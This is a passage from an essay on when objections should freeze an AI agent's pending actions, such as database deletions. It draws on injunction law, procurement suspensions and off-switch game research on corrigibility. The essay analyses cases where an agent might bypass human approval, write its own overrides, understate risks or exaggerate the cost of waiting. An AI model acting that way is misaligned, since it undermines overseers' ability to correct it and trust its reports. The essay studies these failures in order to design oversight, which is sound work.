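When an objection arrives, nobody has yet checked whether it is right. Suppose an agent has moved half of a company's customer records to a new system when a colleague objects that the totals look wrong. If the software pauses the move, both halves of the data stay where they are while somebody checks the totals. If the agent reverses the move, it acts on an unchecked claim and may overwrite changes that staff have since made in the new system. If the totals are fine, it also has to redo the move.

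A reversal is itself an action, and it can be irreversible. The agent that deleted the certificate's link presumably thought it was correcting a mistake, but the deletion caused a new outage for the website's visitors. So a proposal to undo finished work should go through the same steps as any other pending action, and somebody else should be able to object to it.

Debating an objection before acting on it can take too long when an agent's finished work is still doing harm. If an agent has published a folder of medical records by mistake, the operator should hide the folder while people debate the objection. The operator doesn't need to delete it yet, and can make it public again if the objection was wrong.

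### Objections that somebody can check

A system that accepts every objection can easily stall. *Self-Evolving Coordination Protocol in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (de la Chica Rodriguez and Vera Díaz, 2026) describes a small experiment in which six AI modules judged six designs for a computer network that has to reach agreement even if some of its computers are faulty or malicious. Each module had its own speciality, such as proofs, efficiency or simplicity. All six designs met the technical requirements.

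When any module could veto a design, none of the six designs passed. Modules specialising in proofs objected to the efficient designs, and those specialising in efficiency objected to the ones with clear proofs. When the software averaged the modules' scores instead, all six passed, because enough support from the others could outweigh any objection. The modules then devised their own procedure, which accepted two designs, or three after one revision.

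Under that procedure, an objection counts only if it identifies a concrete fault, not a mere preference, and points to where in the design somebody can check it. The procedure cannot accept a design while such an objection remains unresolved, however many modules support the design.

The experiment is weak evidence that this rule works. It ran only once, and its procedure differed from the plain veto in its other filters as well as its rule about objections. The number of designs accepted also doesn't show whether they were the right ones. In the experiment, an objection lapsed only when the module that raised it withdrew it or acknowledged a rebuttal. That would be a mistake in a freeze, because a person who benefits from a delay would have no reason to do either. The decision-maker should judge whether somebody has answered the objection.

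The rule still makes sense because, as in the archive example, waiting helps only if somebody can learn something in the meantime. An objection like "I don't think we should delete this" gives the decision-maker nothing to check, but they can check "The auditors asked for the 2023 invoices on Tuesday" with one phone call.

Requiring a checkable objection is a much lower standard than requiring proof. Ali's gate required proof, which worked because the task contained all the relevant facts. In the false accusation study, the decisive fact was always somewhere the agent could not look, and a justified objection can depend on such a fact too. If the auditors made their request by phone, no log will contain it, and a rule that required proof before pausing the deletion would reject an objection from the one person who took the call.

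The requirement can also vary with the objector. Users should be able to freeze their own agents without giving a reason. An operator could do the same if it tells the user why soon afterwards. Monitors and other agents can reasonably face a stricter test, since they can easily attach the command and the relevant rule, and software can check whether the command breaks that rule.

Outsiders need a test they can meet. They should have to say how the action affects them and name something for the decision-maker to check, but they should not have to attach evidence from systems they cannot see. The Philadelphia police had no access to Anthropic's logs, so they could only have said that the form was for witnesses and asked whether there was a witness.

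## Weighing a wrong freeze against a wrong action

An objection that can be checked may still be wrong, and someone has to decide before the check is finished whether to freeze the action. Judges face the same problem with interim injunctions, where they have to allow or forbid an act months or years before a trial establishes who was right.

English judges use an approach that dates from 1975. American Cyanamid had a patent on artificial surgical stitches that dissolve in the body, and it wanted to stop its competitor Ethicon from launching a similar product before the trial. The Court of Appeal refused because, on the written evidence, it did not think Cyanamid had shown that Ethicon would infringe the patent. Diplock (1975), in *American Cyanamid Co v Ethicon Ltd*, rejected this reasoning on behalf of the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court. The evidence was incomplete and nobody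 had cross-examined the witnesses, so a rule that depended on whether the claimant's chances were above or below 50% would defeat the purpose of an interim order. Judges now ask four questions:

1. Is there a serious question for the trial to settle? A frivolous claim fails here, but the claimant doesn't have to be more likely than not to win.
2. If the act goes ahead and the claimant later wins, would money make up for the harm, and could the defendant pay it? If so, the judge should normally refuse the injunction, however strong the claim looks.
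3. If not, would money make up for the defendant's loss from a mistaken injunction, and could the claimant pay it? If so, the judge should normally grant the injunction.
4. If money might not be enough for one side or both, where does the "balance of convenience" lie? The judge looks for the course that risks less harm beyond repair and, if the two are about equal, leaves things as they are.

Ethicon had not started selling its stitches, so an injunction would not close any factories or put anyone out of work. Without one, Cyanamid could have lost its chance to establish its own product during the two or three years before a trial. The House of Lords restored the injunction.

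### Harm that money can repair

The questions about money test whether a harm is reversible. A court cannot undo sales that a competitor has already made, but it can order compensation, so the harm is compensable in the same sense as an agent's mistaken payment that the recipient will refund. A loss caused by an agent is compensable only if its user or operator can cover it, because the agent has no money of its own.

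Compensation does not have to be perfect. Hill (2025), in *Commercial Injunction*, quotes an appeal judge who said that the boundary between adequate and inadequate compensation "is not a precise one". In a later round of the same patent case, one of three appeal judges thought money would be adequate compensation for the loss, and the other two disagreed.

A recent case shows how much the answer can matter. Two companies linked to Jacob Corlett, whose own company had briefly owned the parcel firm Yodel, claimed a right to most of Yodel's shares. They asked for an injunction to stop its new owner from reorganising it, which would involve closing five depots and merging some operations. The judge agreed that there was a serious question about the shares. He refused the injunction anyway, because Yodel would still exist after the reorganisation and money could compensate the two companies for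 any loss. Yodel was also losing millions of pounds a month, and a delay might have held up its recovery until 2026. Newey (2025), in *Yodel Delivery Network Limited v Jacob Corlett & Ors*, upheld the refusal as the course likely to cause "the least irremediable prejudice". (English judges used to ask the same questions when a losing bidder challenged a public contract, but Keyser (2026), in *Parkingeye Limited v Velindre University NHS Trust & Anor*, had to apply a new statutory test, which comes up later.)

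American federal courts demand more of the objector. In 2008 the US Supreme Court considered whether the Navy could train with sonar off southern California, where environmental groups said the sound injured whales and dolphins. A lower court had ordered the Navy to switch off its sonar whenever anyone spotted a marine mammal within 2,200 yards, instead of the 200 yards the Navy had accepted. Roberts (2008), in *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council, Inc.*, lifted that restriction. Someone who wants an interim injunction has to show that:

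- they are likely to win the case
- they are likely to suffer irreparable harm without the injunction
- the balance of hardship favours them
- an injunction is in the public interest

The lower courts had thought a possibility of irreparable harm was enough if the objector had a strong case. Roberts held that the harm had to be likely, and that in any event the Navy's need for realistic training plainly outweighed it. Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg dissented and defended a sliding scale, under which an objector who is very likely to win can get an injunction even when harm is less likely.

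### The threshold

A sliding scale can easily be written as a formula, as a federal appeals court did in 1986. Hospital Products, a small maker of surgical staplers, had dropped its distributor, American Hospital Supply, which obtained an injunction keeping the contract in force until trial. A mistake either way could have been serious. The distributor held at least $10 million of unsold staplers, and Hospital Products was too close to bankruptcy to compensate it for the loss. But the injunction might put Hospital Products out of business, and the company filed for bankruptcy two months later.

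Posner (1986), in *American Hospital Supply Corporation v. Hospital Products Limited*, upheld the injunction and wrote that a judge should "minimize the costs of being mistaken". His formula condensed an analysis that courts already used and that the legal scholar John Leubsdorf had examined in 1978. Applied to an agent's pending action, it needs three quantities:

- p, the chance that the objection is right
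- L, the loss if a bad action goes ahead
- D, the cost of delaying a good action

| | Objection is right | Objection is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Freeze the action | No loss | D |
| Let it go ahead | L | No loss |

Freezing the action costs (1 − p) × D on average, and letting it go ahead costs p × L. The decision-maker should therefore freeze it if:

p × L > (1 − p) × D

Moving the terms with p to one side gives p × (L + D) > D, so the chance that the objection is right has to exceed a threshold:

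p* = D / (L + D)

Suppose an agent has copied a company's customer records to a new system and is about to delete the old database. A colleague objects that some records never arrived. If she is right, the deletion will cost the company $500,000, and if she is wrong, keeping the old system running while somebody checks will cost $8,000. The company should therefore freeze the deletion if the chance that she is right is above 8,000 ÷ 508,000, or about 1.6%, even if it thinks she is probably mistaken. About 62 unnecessary freezes would cost as much as one bad deletion.

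Now suppose the command and the objection are the same, but the company can restore the data from a tested backup for $1,000. L falls to $1,000 and the threshold rises to 8,000 ÷ 9,000, or about 89%, so the deletion should go ahead unless the colleague is more than 89% likely to be right.

The courts' tests would give somewhat different answers. A 5% chance of losing $500,000 is well above the formula's threshold, but the colleague would fail under *Winter* because neither her success nor the harm is likely. *American Cyanamid* is closer to the formula, since she would need only a serious question to be tried, and the court would then consider what money can repair. But Diplock would let a judge consider the strength of each side's case only when the irreparable harms are similar, whereas p always counts in the formula. The English test seems the better model for agents, because *Winter*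 treats an injunction as an extraordinary remedy, while delaying a database deletion overnight is a fairly ordinary inconvenience.

### When the decision-maker makes mistakes

The formula assumes that somebody will find the right answer during the freeze. Real decision-makers sometimes let a bad action through or cancel a good one. Let c be the chance that the decision-maker cancels a bad action, w the chance that they cancel a good one, and V the extra loss when they do. A freeze is then worthwhile if:

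p × c × L > (1 − p) × (D + w × V)

The left side is smaller than before because the freeze prevents only some of the bad actions. The right side is larger because a good action may now end in cancellation instead of just a delay. The threshold becomes:

p* = (D + w × V) / (c × L + D + w × V)

For the database without a backup, suppose that wrongly cancelling the deletion costs a further $40,000.

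| Decision-maker | Cancels bad deletions | Cancels good deletions | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 100% | 0% | 1.6% |
| Careful | 80% | 10% | 2.9% |
| Approves nearly everything | 5% | 0% | 24% |
| Tosses a coin | 50% | 50% | 10% |

When so much is at stake, a few mistakes by the decision-maker hardly affect whether a freeze is worth its $8,000 cost. But if the decision-maker catches only 5% of bad deletions, about the share Anthropic's testers caught late in their sessions, the objection has to be fairly convincing to justify the freeze.

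The coin has a lower threshold than the reviewer who approves nearly everything, but only because it cancels half of all deletions, good and bad. It is never the best choice, because the company should let the deletion go ahead if the chance of a bad deletion is low and cancel it without a delay if the chance is high.

### When the agent should ask

Often nobody has objected, and the agent has to decide whether to give somebody the chance. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, modelled this choice with a robot and a human. The robot wants to do whatever is best for the human, but it does not know the value of a proposed action to her, U, which may be positive or negative. She knows U but cannot spell out her preferences in advance. The robot has three options:

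- act immediately, which is worth U
- switch itself off, which is worth 0
- propose the action and wait, so that she can either allow it or switch the robot off

A rational human allows the action if U is positive and stops it if U is negative. Waiting is therefore worth U or 0, whichever is larger. The larger of two numbers is never less than either of them, so waiting is at least as good as acting or switching off in every possible case. It must also be at least as good on average:

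E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0)

Here E means the average over everything the robot thinks possible. If the robot believes the action could be good or bad, waiting is strictly better.

Suppose an agent thinks a deletion has a 99% chance of saving $20,000 and a 1% chance of losing $500,000. Acting immediately is worth 0.99 × $20,000 − 0.01 × $500,000, or $14,800. If the agent asks a rational human, she will stop the bad deletion, so asking is worth 0.99 × $20,000, or $19,800. The $5,000 difference is the value of her information, so the agent gains by asking even though it is confident and probably right.

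The result depends on some generous assumptions. *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile* identifies three of them: the game is played only once, the human is rational and her feedback is free. (CIRL is the framework behind the game, and corrigibility is an AI system's willingness to let people correct it.) Small changes to these assumptions can produce an agent that does not defer. If asking delays every good deletion at a cost of $8,000, the average cost is $7,920, which is more than the $5,000 gain, so the agent should go ahead without asking. The threshold formula gives the same answer, because a 1% risk is below 1.6%.

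### A human who gets it wrong

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. Offering the child a big red off switch would be irresponsible, because the car's task is clear and the child's decision to press the switch would have little to do with how well the car was driving.

They also worked out a more general case, in which the robot's beliefs about U follow a bell curve with average μ and variance σ², and the human makes mistakes mainly when little is at stake. The robot's gain from asking is:

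σ² × (how strongly her answer responds to U) − |μ| × (chance that she overrules the robot's best guess)

The part after the minus sign is the robot's expected loss if her decisions were random. The part before it is larger when the robot is less sure of U and when she is better at telling good actions from bad ones. So an agent should ask a competent person when it is unsure, and has less reason to ask when it is confident and the person is erratic.

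Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, dropped the bell curve and allowed the human to have different error rates for good and bad actions. By their method, asking beats acting immediately if the losses she prevents by stopping bad actions exceed the gains she forgoes by stopping good ones. In the $20,000 deletion, with free feedback, this gives:

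| Good deletions she wrongly stops | Bad deletions she has to stop for asking to pay |
|---|---|
| 1% | 4% |
| 10% | 40% |
| More than about 25% | Asking doesn't pay even if she stops them all |

Needless refusals do so much damage because 99% of the deletions are good. An inattentive reviewer can still be worth asking if they seldom refuse without a reason.

The same reasoning is dangerous if the agent is wrong about itself. A robot that is certain of U has nothing to learn from a human, so any chance that she will make a mistake is a reason to bypass her. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves that when the human is not fully rational, an agent that keeps its off switch working must be uncertain about what she wants. But an agent that has no idea what people want can't do much for them. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that the robot was most useful when its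 uncertainty matched the evidence.

In *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, Neth (2025) gives two reasons why even a suitably uncertain agent might not defer. The agent might not value learning, and if it does, it might not be certain that asking will reveal what people prefer. For example, an employee who approves by reflex tells the agent very little about whether the company wants the deletion.

### What each side knows

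The human in the original game knows everything that matters, whereas an administrator may know much less than the agent about a particular command. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, illustrate the problem with an agent that has some code for deleting files. The human knows which version of the operating system she has. The agent knows which version the code was written for. The four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these payoffs:

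| Her system | Legacy code, for version 1.0 | Modern code, for version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 (the computer crashes) |
| Version 2.0 | −1 (nothing happens) | +5 |

If the agent always asks "Shall I run the code?" and says nothing else, the human should refuse if she has version 1.0, where running the code has an average payoff of −1, and agree if she has version 2.0, where the average is +2. With these choices, the average payoff across all four combinations is 1.

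The agent can do better by asking the human only about modern code and running legacy code without asking. That raises the average to 1.75, because legacy code never does much harm and the human no longer blocks it when it would have worked. So an agent that shares the human's goals can have a good reason to bypass her.

But if the agent tells her which code it has, she can allow the two good combinations and block the two bad ones, and the average rises to 2. Garber and colleagues prove that if one side can pass on everything it has observed, the other can decide alone without any loss. Partial improvements are less predictable, because giving the human a little more information, or letting the two exchange limited messages, can lead an ideal agent to ask less often. A request for approval therefore needs to include the facts that could change the answer, as a deletion notice does.

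Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond, in *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game*, ask whether agents that would each defer when alone will still defer when they are together. They may not, because an agent that expects another to act first stands to lose by waiting. If two shopping agents are trying to buy the last seat on a flight, for example, both users might prefer to be asked first, but the agent that stops to ask loses the seat.

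### Where the numbers come from

Judge Luther Swygert, who dissented in the stapler case, thought the formula offered "a seductive but deceptive security". He complained that the majority never put numbers on its variables, and he doubted that anyone could. Posner agreed that judges usually cannot quantify them, and he meant the formula as an aid to thinking. He described the distributor's threatened loss only as "substantial".

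Rough guesses are often good enough, though, when the chance that an objection is right is far from the threshold. If the colleague in the database example has a 10% chance of being right, freezing is correct if the loss would be more than $72,000, so the company could have overestimated the loss almost sevenfold and still made the right choice. If her chance is only 3%, overestimating the loss by a factor of just under two would be enough to make freezing the wrong choice.

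This calculation also helps with harms that have no obvious price. The lower court in the sonar case concluded from the Navy's own figures that the training would cause 564 physical injuries to marine mammals. Nobody can put a dollar value on a dolphin's hearing or on a patient's loss when an agent discloses a diagnosis. But if wrongly freezing the disclosure costs $8,000 and the objection has a 10% chance of being right, the decision-maker only has to judge whether preventing the disclosure is worth more than $72,000. That judgment is still uncomfortable, and people will disagree about it.

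Estimates can also come from someone with an interest in the result. In the sonar case, the Supreme Court relied on senior Navy officers' estimates of how badly the restrictions would affect training, although the lower court had called the Navy's concerns speculative. Roberts argued that judges should defer to the military's professional judgement. An operator should be much less willing to defer to an agent. If the agent in the deletion example reports a 0.1% risk when the true risk is 1%, asking appears to be worth about $500 instead of $5,000. An agent trained to finish tasks may also exaggerate the cost of waiting.

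If possible, the decision-maker should get the figures from sources other than the agent. Backup records show what a restoration would involve, accounts show what a day's delay costs, and records of past objections show how often similar ones were right. The agent can add what it knows about the task, but the decision-maker should give little weight to its estimate of its own reliability.

### When a fixed rule does better

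Weighing each objection takes time. In *American Cyanamid*, the argument over a temporary order took three days before the first judge and eight in the Court of Appeal, and the lawyers expected another 12 in the House of Lords. A fixed rule, such as freezing any deletion of a production database that somebody objects to, takes no time to apply, but it doesn't account for differences between cases, which is why Diplock wanted judges to keep their discretion.

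Suppose 10% of objections to deletions are right and each unnecessary freeze costs $8,000. The company could always freeze, never freeze, or have somebody screen each objection first. The screener correctly dismisses 80% of the wrong objections but also dismisses 15% of the right ones. If the check during a freeze always finds the right answer, the average cost per objection is:

| Loss from a bad deletion | Always freeze | Never freeze | Screen first |
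|---|---|---|---|
| $500,000 | $7,200 | $50,000 | $8,940 |
| $72,000 | $7,200 | $7,200 | $2,520 |
| $1,000 | $7,200 | $100 | $1,455 |

Screening does best in the middle row, where the two mistakes cost about the same overall. In the top row, the screener avoids most of the unnecessary freezes, but the few bad deletions that get through cost more than those freezes would have. To beat the fixed rule there, the screener would have to dismiss fewer than about 11.5% of the valid objections. In the bottom row, the company should let the deletions go ahead and restore the data when necessary. The table leaves out the screener's time, and including it would make both fixed rules look better.

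A rule is also harder for an agent to reason its way out of. The agent in the off-switch game defers on the basis of its own estimates, so an error in them can stop it from deferring just when someone needs to correct it. MIRI's *New paper*, a summary of work by Carey at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues for systems that obey shutdown commands under weaker assumptions. For example, obedience could depend on one small module that engineers have verified, rather than on all the agent's beliefs about human values.

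*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proposes another kind of fixed priority. It gives an agent five separate goals and ranks deference to people and keeping the off switch available above task performance. The goals' weights are so far apart that no amount of success at the task can make up for disobeying. *The Oversight Game* (2025) instead has the agent learn from rewards when to act and when to ask. This should spare people some unnecessary questions, but how reliably the agent asks then depends on how reliable those rewards are.

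A fixed rule works badly when the harm from a delay varies widely within a class of action, as it does for court filings. The operator can add an exception for urgent filings, because software can read the deadline and send only those cases to a person for a quick decision. For all other cases, the operator can work out the threshold once for each class of action, before any agent or objector has a stake in the answer.

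## Laws under which an objection suspends automatically

For some classes of acts, legislators have decided in advance that an objection alone suspends the act. A losing bidder can keep a British hospital from signing a contract, and a homeowner can keep a German city from enforcing a demolition order by sending a letter. In both cases the suspension begins before anyone has judged whether the objector is right. What happens next depends on the exceptions in the law and on who must go to court to change the result.

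### Public contracts in the UK

When a public authority in the UK buys something large, suppliers usually compete for the contract under published criteria. Once the authority has signed with the winner, a loser who proves that the competition was unlawful can often get only money. The Procurement Act 2023, which took effect in February 2025, therefore delays the signature:

1. The authority sends each bidder whose bid it assessed an explanation of how it judged that bid and the winning one.
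2. It publishes a contract award notice, announcing that it intends to sign.
3. A standstill period of eight working days begins on the day of publication. If the notice appears on a Monday, the period ends on Wednesday of the following week, unless there is a holiday or the authority chooses a longer period.
4. If a supplier starts a claim in court during the standstill, and the authority receives notice of it in the same period, the authority may not sign.
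5. The bar lasts until the first court has dealt with the claim, unless a judge lifts or changes it sooner.

In *Lifting Standstills under the Procurement Act 2023*, Henty and Bayliss (2026) point out that the Act's automatic bar reverses the usual rule in commercial litigation, where the claimant has to ask for an injunction.

A supplier generally has 30 days to sue, but a claim made in the third week normally does not trigger an automatic suspension, so the supplier has to ask a judge for one. Ward Hadaway's *Procurement in a Nutshell* notes that the 2015 regulations, which the Act replaced, did not limit the automatic suspension to the standstill period, so a claim could trigger it at any time before the authority signed the contract.

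But the old suspension was easy to remove. A judge had to ask whether an interim injunction would have been appropriate without the suspension, and could lift the suspension only if the answer was no. The judge applied the *American Cyanamid* test, under which an objector whom money could compensate normally loses, and a bidder who wants a contract for the profit has trouble showing that money is not enough. So the authority had to go to court, but once there it was in almost as good a position as if the bidder had asked for an injunction.

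In a 2020 policy paper, quoted in Keyser's judgment on the new test, the government said it had no official statistics but believed authorities had won about two thirds of the 2017 hearings on lifting a suspension. That rough figure covers only one year and leaves out disputes in which the authority never asked the court to lift the suspension. The suspension seems to have become weaker later. Pinsent Masons' *First Procurement Act 2023 case signals automatic suspension test shift* quotes the firm's procurement expert Totis Kotsonis, who said that in recent years it was unusual for a court to keep one in place. Local Government Lawyer's *High Court lifts automatic suspension in procurement dispute* reports a case about a £46 million contract for care equipment and services in Devon. The judge lifted the suspension because damages would be enough, and also refused to speed up the trial.

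Lifting the suspension often ended the dispute because challengers then withdrew their claims, according to *New Approach to Automatic Suspensions under Procurement Act 2023*, a briefing by the law firm Tughans.

### The hospital car parks

Parkingeye manages about 59 car parks at five hospital sites for Cardiff and Vale University Health Board in Wales. Parking there is free, so much of the work is keeping out drivers who are not visiting the hospital. In July 2025 Velindre University NHS Trust invited bids for a new contract on the board's behalf. Parkingeye scored 68% and lost to National Parking Control Group, which scored 84%.

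The award notice came out on Christmas Eve. Parkingeye had not sued by January 7, when the standstill of eight working days was about to end. The health board extended the standstill that day, and Parkingeye sued on January 19. The authorities then found an error in the explanations they had sent to bidders and published a corrected notice, which started a new standstill. Parkingeye sued again during that period.

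One of Parkingeye's many complaints was that the tender valued the contract at about £100,000, the amount the health board expected to earn from it. According to the authorities' own evidence, the winning company stood to take in at least £10 million.

In March 2026 the authorities asked the court to lift the suspension. Keyser refused on May 1, in the first judgment on section 102 of the new Act. Section 102 requires a judge to consider the public interest, the interests of suppliers (including whether damages would be adequate for the claimant) and anything else the judge finds relevant. The public interest includes awarding contracts lawfully and avoiding delays in supplying what the contract covers. The Act does not rank these considerations.

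The authorities argued that the suspension could be lifted because the possibility of damages was enough to uphold the law. Keyser rejected this because damages are available in any such case, so the principle that awards must be lawful would never affect an interim decision. He took the principle to mean that an authority should not award a contract while a court is still deciding whether the award is lawful. The Act's examples of where delay matters are defence, security and the continuing provision of public services. He concluded that the main concern was people going without a service, and that an authority's preference for a different supplier carried less weight. There is no formal presumption in favour of the suspension, but lifting it will generally require "a very persuasive countervailing public interest" or an overriding private one.

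The authorities had neither. Parkingeye would keep running the car parks during the dispute. The new contract promised a staffed helpdesk, but the existing contract already required one and the health board had never insisted on it. The board also wanted a share of the income from parking charges, and Parkingeye had offered to match the share offered by the winning bidder during the suspension.

Parkingeye had claimed no damages and argued that damages therefore could not be an adequate remedy. Keyser compared this to pulling oneself up by one's own bootstraps, and found that money would adequately compensate Parkingeye. Under the old test, that finding would have ended the suspension. He also described the claim as rather "scatter-gun", but he did not let the strength of either side's case affect the result.

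If Parkingeye won damages later, the health board would pay twice, once to the new company for running the car parks and once to Parkingeye for not running them, and the second payment would come out of a health budget. That payment can be a reason for a freeze, even though the threshold formula treats a loss that money can repair as a weak one. An agent's operator should likewise count compensation as part of the loss from a bad action, along with any uncompensated harm to people.

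Parkingeye's offer to match the revenue share also made the suspension cheaper for the other side. A colleague who objects to the deletion of an old database could do the same by paying for its storage while somebody checks. Keyser also made Parkingeye promise to cover losses caused by the delay if the court later decided it should. Tughans points out that a bidder needs enough money to back such a promise.

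The delay could still be long. Keyser thought a judgment was achievable by the end of 2026, which would keep the contract frozen for almost a year. Kotsonis says procurement challenges take years to get through the courts, and suggests that a specialist tribunal might help.

### What has happened since

Williams, in *Automatic suspensions under the Procurement Act 2023*, calls the judgment a radical shift and thinks the onus may now be on authorities to justify lifting a suspension. His firm represented Parkingeye, but Pinsent Masons reached much the same view. Pinsent Masons also reported that the authorities were seeking permission to appeal, and that other High Court judges need not follow the ruling, though departing from it would be unusual.

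Hickie (2026), in *Stephen Kosmin acts for contracting authority in successfully resisting application under s.102*, reports only one more judgment on section 102 by November 3, 2026, so the Court of Appeal had presumably not ruled on the test by then. In this second case, Cambridgeshire County Council had excluded Verity Healthcare from a competition for home care worth about £928 million. The competition was still running, so Verity had to ask the court for a suspension instead of getting one automatically. Verity lost because it had sued too late, so the case gives little guidance on how judges will weigh the public interest.

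The law firm Osborne Clarke notes that the old regulations and the new Act will both operate for some time. Two bidders with identical complaints could therefore get different results, depending on which rules govern their competition.

In Ireland, a legal challenge can also suspend the award of a contract. Dublin City Council had chosen a new company, Apcoa, to clamp illegally parked cars, and the existing contractor went to court. In June 2026, the council asked the court to lift the suspension on the €51.2 million contract (The Irish Times, *Council asks court to lift suspension on awarding of Dublin clamping service*, 2026). Two months later, a judgment allowed the council to proceed, at least for the time being (Glackin, *Court judgment clears way for Dublin City Council to proceed*, 2026).

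In Cardiff and in Dublin, the objector was the company that already had the work. It can earn money from a suspension even if it eventually loses, because the authority usually has to extend the old contract in the meantime. (Ways to discourage this come up later.)

### The American stay

In the US, a company that thinks a federal agency has broken the rules in awarding a contract can protest to the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which works for Congress. Under the Competition in Contracting Act of 1984, a protest made before the award stops the agency from awarding the contract. A later protest can stop the winner's work, but only if GAO notifies the agency within ten days of the award. If the agency owes the loser a debriefing (an explanation of the decision), the deadline is the later of that date and five days after the date offered for the debriefing. Either suspension is called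 a stay. GAO has 100 days to decide the protest.

An agency can override the stay without asking GAO or a judge. A senior procurement official has to find in writing that urgent and compelling circumstances do not allow the agency to wait or, if it has already awarded the contract, that going ahead is in the best interests of the United States. The official may not delegate this decision. A protester who thinks the override is unjustified has to sue. An operator that copied this rule for AI agents would also need the ban on delegation, or the agent might write its own overrides.

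GAO usually meets its deadline. In its annual report of November 23, 2026, GAO states that it decided every protest within 100 days during the fiscal year. Early in that year, however, a government shutdown stopped GAO's protest work for 43 days while 249 cases were open. GAO extended deadlines by up to 43 days, so a protest could take 143 days. An operator that sets a deadline for deciding objections also has to make sure someone is working when it falls.

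The yearly statistics from GAO (2025) give two very different pictures of how often protesters succeed:

| Fiscal year | Cases filed | Decisions on the merits | Protests sustained | Sustain rate | Protesters who got some relief |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 1,897 | 581 | 85 | 15% | 48% |
| 2022 | 1,658 | 455 | 59 | 13% | 51% |
| 2023 | 2,025 | 608 | 188 | 31% | 57% |
| 2024 | 1,803 | 386 | 61 | 16% | 52% |
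| 2025 | 1,688 | 380 | 53 | 14% | 52% |

The sustain rate counts only protests that GAO decided on the merits, and most protests never get that far. In many of them, the agency gives in first. It may reopen the competition or reassess the bids, and GAO then closes the case without a ruling. The last column includes these protesters as well as those who won. Applied to the 1,676 protests that GAO closed in 2025, 52% is about 870, of which GAO sustained only 53. (The sustain rate was higher in 2023 mostly because of protests about one large IT procurement.)

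Neither rate measures how often protesters are right. The 14% leaves out cases in which the agency recognized its mistake and corrected it, and the 52% includes cases in which the agency gave in for other reasons, possibly just to get the contract moving again. GAO notes that agencies do not report their reasons. If only the 53 sustained protests were justified, then about 3% of all closed protests were justified.

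An operator that uses its own records to estimate how often objections are right will have the same difficulty. In the earlier example, where a bad deletion costs $72,000, a freeze is worthwhile if more than 10% of objections are right, so the operator should let the deletions go ahead at 3% and freeze them at 52%. The operator therefore needs to record both that somebody withdrew an action and why.

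### A justified protest that came too late

GAO's 2025 report also describes what can happen without a stay. The Air Force wanted portable satellite terminals and required them to be certified by the time companies submitted their bids. ATP Gov offered a certified terminal for about $300 million. Its competitor iGov offered one for about $180 million that would have to be modified and then recertified. The Air Force chose iGov and let it seek certification afterwards.

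ATP protested, but not within five days of its debriefing, so there was no automatic stay and iGov kept working. In December 2024, GAO sustained the protest and recommended that the Air Force reassess the bids or rerun the competition with its actual requirements. ATP had a reasonable grievance, since it said it would have offered a more capable terminal if it had known that certification could wait.

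The Air Force accepted that the decision contained no errors of fact or law but refused to carry out the main recommendation. It argued that ending iGov's contract after months of work would cost too much and that the delay would harm national security. GAO can only make recommendations, and it concluded that ATP had been left with "no effective relief" apart from the cost of the protest. GAO also noted that the Air Force had made the problem worse by waiting more than a month to raise it while work continued.

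The stay might not have changed the outcome, because the Air Force could have overridden it. But to do so, an official would have had to justify the urgency in writing near the start, before the work already done became a reason to continue. An agent that keeps moving customer records after someone objects can create the same problem in minutes. Most of the records will have moved by the time anyone reads the objection, and the operator may decide that reversing the transfer is no longer worth the trouble.

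### Germany's general rule

German law applies automatic suspension to far more than contracts. Section 80 of the administrative court code covers orders that a public authority makes in an individual case, such as an order to demolish a shed or close a restaurant. The owner can usually file an objection with the authority within a month or, where the law provides for no objection, sue instead. Either step suspends the order, and the owner does not first have to show that it is unlawful. Without suspension, an owner could win the case but gain little because the shed was already gone. Germany's constitutional court has linked the suspension rule to the right to effective protection by the courts.

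There are several exceptions:

- demands for taxes, fees and similar public charges
- urgent measures by police officers
- cases listed in other federal or state laws, which include neighbours' challenges to most building permits
- third parties' challenges to approvals for certain transport and mobile phone projects
- orders that the authority has declared immediately enforceable

The state can repay a wrongly collected tax, but it would have trouble paying its bills if every objection delayed collection. Delaying an urgent police measure may be dangerous. Courts have extended the exception for such measures to traffic signs, so a driver who objects to a stop sign must still obey it.

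The last exception could have defeated the rule, because it lets the authority switch off the suspension. Except in an emergency, the authority must therefore explain in writing why this particular order cannot wait. Repeating the reasons for the order is generally not enough. The owner can then ask a court to restore the suspension, and the court can also tell the authority to reverse steps it has already taken. Unlike Keyser, German judges briefly consider the merits at this stage. They see no public interest in immediately enforcing an obviously unlawful order.

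When one of the exceptions applies, the objector has to reach a judge before the action is finished. In February 2020, Tesla was clearing a pine forest near Berlin to build a car factory, under an early permit that environmental groups had challenged. The appeal court ordered Tesla to stop while it considered the groups' request, because the remaining trees could have been felled in about three days, leaving nothing to decide. Five days later the court rejected the request and the felling continued, so the order delayed the work by less than a week.

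### Deportation and irreversible harm

The exceptions in German law reflect how much harm a delay can do. The European Court of Human Rights started instead with irreversible harm. The European Convention on Human Rights guarantees the right to an effective remedy, and the court has had to decide whether an appeal against deportation is effective if the government can deport the person before a judge reads it.

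In *Čonka v Belgium* (2002), a Roma family from Slovakia could have asked Belgium's highest administrative court for an urgent stay, but the request would not have automatically suspended their deportation. Belgium relied on a working arrangement under which officials and the court kept in touch about such cases. The European Court of Human Rights held that this was not enough, because a remedy must be able to prevent acts "whose effects are potentially irreversible", and people need a guarantee of that rather than a practice officials might not follow.

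*Gebremedhin v France* (2007) concerned an Eritrean photojournalist who had asked for asylum at a Paris airport. French law gave a judge 48 hours to rule on an urgent application, but the police could remove the applicant before the ruling. The court held that when there are substantial grounds to fear torture or similar treatment in the destination country, an appeal must automatically suspend the removal. Later that year, France introduced an appeal that suspends removal for people refused asylum at the border.

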